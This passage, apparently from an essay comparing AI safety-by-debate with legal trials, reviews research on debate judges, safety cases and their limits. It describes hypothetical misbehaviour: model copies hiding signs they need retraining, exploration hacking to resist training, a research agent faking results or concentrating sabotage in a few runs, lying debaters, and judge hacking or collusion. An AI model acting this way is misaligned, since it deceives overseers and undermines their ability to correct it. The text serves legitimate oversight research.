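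Copies also overlook the same things. Suppose each of two lawyers has a 20% chance of missing an important document. If they miss things independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. Two copies that always miss the same documents will both miss it 20% of the time, so the second debater adds nothing to the search. Frank's worry about facts that never reach the judge is therefore more serious in AI debate than in court, especially when debaters have to find the evidence themselves.

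In court, an important fact usually helps one side's client, so somebody has a reason to reveal it. In AI debate, the only such reason is the reward for winning. A fact will stay hidden if both copies of the model would give up some reward to hide it, as they might with a sign that the model needs retraining.

Two copies of the same model can also hold private information. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both roles, but each copy reasoned privately before writing its statement. If that reasoning revealed a weakness in the copy's own solution, the copy could leave it out of the statement, and its opponent would have to find the weakness independently.

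### Skill, money and time

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues list the standard complaints about adversarial trials. The more skilful lawyer can win with tricks. American prosecutors have more money than most defendants, as well as help from the police and crime laboratories. Lawyers withhold evidence to surprise their opponents, and trials are so expensive that many defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests. In AI debate, putting the same model on both sides removes most of the differences in skill and information, and models can argue at length for very little money.

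The court evidence about wealth and overworked lawyers matters much less in AI debate. If the debaters are different models, a developer can rerun the debate with the sides swapped. If the same debater wins both times, its skill probably mattered more than the answer it defended.

Even when the debaters are evenly matched, one answer can be easier to defend than the other. For example, the claim that a program may have a security hole can sound plausible whether or not it is true, while making a convincing case that the program is safe takes a lot of work. Having the debaters swap sides won't reveal this problem, because the answer that is easier to defend will win both times and the result will look reliable.

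The judge's time also remains scarce, and inexpensive AI debaters don't change that if a person has to read their arguments. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the mistaken verdicts in their debates between humans, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

### Documents, oaths and appeals

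Courts have documents, sworn testimony, penalties for lying and appeals. An AI debate has something like documentary evidence when software checks quotations or runs a program. Michael and colleagues suggest adding web links for open-ended questions and even experiments for unsettled scientific ones. A claim that a debater remembers from training but can't trace to a source has no such backing.

Penalties for lying are harder to copy in AI debate. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to rule automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because honest debaters make mistakes and judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway, but at least one debater arguing for the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

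Boudreau and McCubbins could fine liars in their maths experiments because they knew the answers. A developer can likewise penalise a debater for lying about quotations and test results, which can be checked, but not for its opinion of how risky a program is.

AI debate also allows the stricter cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano described. In the version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate before questioning it. Courts can't do this, because a human witness remembers which side called her. The court evidence that witnesses and experts come to favour one side is therefore less worrying for AI debate, provided that developers use this check.

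A developer can easily appeal a doubtful verdict by sending it to another model or to a person. But a second model may make the same mistake, since the best judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their errors. A person, or software that can test the disputed claim, is more likely to catch an error that models share.

### A judge much weaker than the debaters

A trial judge is roughly as capable as the lawyers, but a person judging very advanced models would be less capable than the models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues measured how well judges of different strengths performed, using 13 models and 20 questions from each of four question sets. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge then chose between two answers.

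As a measure of general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. These ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 400 points means that the stronger model should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

Judges with higher ratings did better on three of the four question sets. The debaters' ratings made almost no difference to how often they misled the judge. Engels and colleagues estimated how well a weaker model could oversee one rated 400 points higher if developers could use several steps and let each newly checked model judge the next. The estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The other three tests gave much lower figures, such as 10% for spotting hidden malicious code, but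 random play almost never succeeds in those tests.

That figure is a projection. The strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart, so the researchers had to assume that the trends would continue well beyond their data. Their models are also old, and nobody had trained them to debate. The finding that the judge's ability mattered much more than the debaters' is better supported. It is mildly reassuring for human judges, who won't improve as fast as models do, but a debater trained against a particular judge might well change the pattern.

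Experiments can only imitate the gap between people and much more capable models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares two ways to imitate it. Hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact, which may make the task too easy. A weak model used as the judge reasons less well, but perhaps so poorly that it can't follow arguments a person would understand.

In research on courts, the closest comparison to an AI debate about advanced mathematics or software is a jury listening to scientists. Levett and Kovera found that an opposing expert didn't help jurors recognise flawed research, which is a better guide to such debates than studies in which judges understand everything they hear. The finding is less relevant when a debater can settle the question by quoting one line.

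Some researchers respond to the gap by making the exchange less adversarial. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. It reports that judges became 12.9% more accurate on average and recommends the method particularly for judges much weaker than the models. Mazur similarly proposed replacing the science court's judges with a mediator.

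### One trial and many training games

A lawyer who finds a trick that fools juries might use it in a few hundred cases, each with different jurors. An AI debater plays far more games during training, often before the same judge, and training reinforces whatever wins, including such tricks.

Suppose a trick for presenting a false answer wins 90% of the time, ordinary arguments win 30% of the time, and the debater starts by using the trick in one debate in a thousand. At first, the trick changes the result of fewer than one debate in a thousand. But if each round of training triples the odds that the debater uses it, matching the ratio of the two success rates, then after seven rounds the debater uses it in more than two thirds of its debates.

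Studies of speaking order, rhetoric and one-sided evidence usually measure how far a bias shifts verdicts when nobody has spent long learning to exploit it. Training AI debaters to win could make that shift much larger, particularly on questions where the judge can't check the decisive claim.

But repetition also helps developers, who can mix in questions with known answers and see which arguments keep fooling the judge. Random mistakes also matter less because they don't push training in a consistent direction.

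### When neither side proves its case

In court, the burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains unproven. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that applying this rule requires a decision-maker to recognise when the evidence is insufficient. Most debate experiments don't test this skill, because the judge sees two answers and one of them is always right. The judge can then pick the right answer just because the other looks worse.

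Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time in such an experiment, and a developer then uses it on 100 new questions. On 40 of them, both debaters are wrong. If the judge must still choose one of the two answers, it will be right on only 51 of the 100, even though it is as good as before at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

The judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues could at least express doubt. Their score was log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who says 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right, while one who says 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. A judge who has no idea but says 90% will average about −1.7, so admitting uncertainty scores better on average.

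The courtroom argument for treating silence as evidence carries over only partly. Shin's reason for counting silence against the better-informed side doesn't apply when the debaters are two copies of the same model with the same material. Silence can still be informative, though, because some answers are easier to prove than others. A capable critic's failure to produce an input that breaks a program is some evidence that the program works. A judge can learn much less from what debaters fail to show about whether a novel's narrator grows more bitter.

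*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters can make accurate statements and lead the judge to the right answer, yet still slant how the judge interprets the evidence. This matters most when a reader uses the debate to make other decisions.

### What a safety case needs from debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It focuses on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch leaves out questions that involve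 value judgments.

The argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as possible.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Courts don't have to prove the first claim about lawyers, because lawyers have clients to satisfy. But an AI debater might practise *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this. In one test, developers stop training a debater, Alice, and train her opponent, Bob, for longer. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding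 back. The test is less convincing if Bob is a copy of Alice, because he may have the same reason to hold back.

Encouragingly, Kenton and colleagues found that training made their model more accurate even when they instructed it to behave in a misaligned way. But a model that drops an instruction when rewarded is easier to correct than one that deliberately resists training. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee against such exploration hacking. Lechner and colleagues raise a simpler worry, that honest debaters may fail to learn good strategies.

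The second claim relies on a hypothetical debate, impossibly long, that covers every argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge deciding each branch. A real debate follows only one branch, but it has to reach nearly the same result as the full debate. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this agreement. Prover-estimator debate, the proposed solution, gives useful answers only when small errors can't overturn the conclusion.

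The full debate must also be right most of the time, which depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues aren't much concerned about random errors, but systematic ones would survive training. They expect reliable human judgment to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. The rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested might cause systematic errors. Because people can't judge every branch, a model would have to imitate their decisions, and it might misrepresent those decisions or even collude with the debaters. The debaters could also use one word in different senses in different branches, and judges who each see only one branch wouldn't notice.

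For the third claim, the developers continue to hold debates about the agent's actions and retrain it while it is in use. This makes repetition a safeguard, because training can correct an agent that starts to behave differently. But the new research questions have no answer key, so the developers would have to trust that the judge is still reliable.

The fourth claim is plausible only if sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million will contain that many. But the average error rate would be the same if one run in ten contained ten bad actions and the rest contained none, and sabotage would then be possible in 10% of runs. A low average error rate therefore doesn't rule out sabotage if the agent can concentrate its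 errors in a few runs.

Buhl and colleagues also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. This protects well against a false paper passing by luck, but poorly against judge hacking, where the paper exploits a weakness in the judge. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is about 3 in 10,000. But if it exploits a weakness that fools the judge 95% of the time, it will pass all five 77% of the time. The rule also excludes some sound papers, since one that passes each debate 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time.

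The argument applies only where a few errors are tolerable. Many court decisions don't meet that condition. For example, a single wrong verdict nearly led to John Thompson's execution. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach to higher-stakes situations, but they don't think current techniques make the argument strong even in lower-stakes ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case more generally for tending to justify a system after developers have built it. Industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

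### Is it worth studying courts and human judges?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should study human judges without waiting for better models. They proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. They thought debate probably amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. It may reduce bias in a judge who accepts correction and increase it in one who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice. If there is a threshold between these two kinds of judge, only experiments can show which side of it people are on.

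In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two debates prove very little, but they support Fuller's advice that arbitrators tell both sides which arguments they find hard to accept. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the larger programme of human debates that followed, which produced the idea of cross-examining a debater.

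Irving and Askell also pointed out that developers have more freedom than researchers who study ordinary life, because they can train judges, select the best and refuse to use debate on questions that people judge badly. Some amateur forecasters consistently predict world events better than their peers, and there may be similarly gifted judges of debates. If so, experiments on ordinary jurors underestimate how well selected judges could do. But people are often clumsy liars, so an honest debater who beats them may still lose to a skilled model. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which an experiment suggests that a method works when it doesn't.

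AI debate could also borrow rules from the law. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* notes that American courts can exclude relevant evidence if it is much more likely to prejudice or confuse a jury than to help it. Developers could train debaters to avoid such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. These rules are a sensible starting point, but lawyers' habits shaped them, and a trained debater may find misleading arguments that no court has needed to ban. *Law Informs Code* (2022) also treats legal argument as a useful model, and quotes a comparison between AI debaters and expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The way Levett and Kovera's jurors responded to experts makes that comparison less reassuring.

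*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* is much more pessimistic, and compares debate to public discussion and markets instead of courts. In public discussion, a simple false idea often beats a true one that takes a textbook to explain. In a competitive market, sellers supply what buyers want, even if buyers are mistaken. If people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get, competition will produce too many lollipops. Competing debaters would likewise supply whatever the judge finds convincing, and would exploit any difference between what is convincing and what is true.

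The market comparison treats the buyers' mistake as fixed, but in a debate the opponent can try to correct the judge's mistake. That may work when the correction is a failing test or a missing line from a document, but it is much less likely to work when the correction is as long as a textbook.
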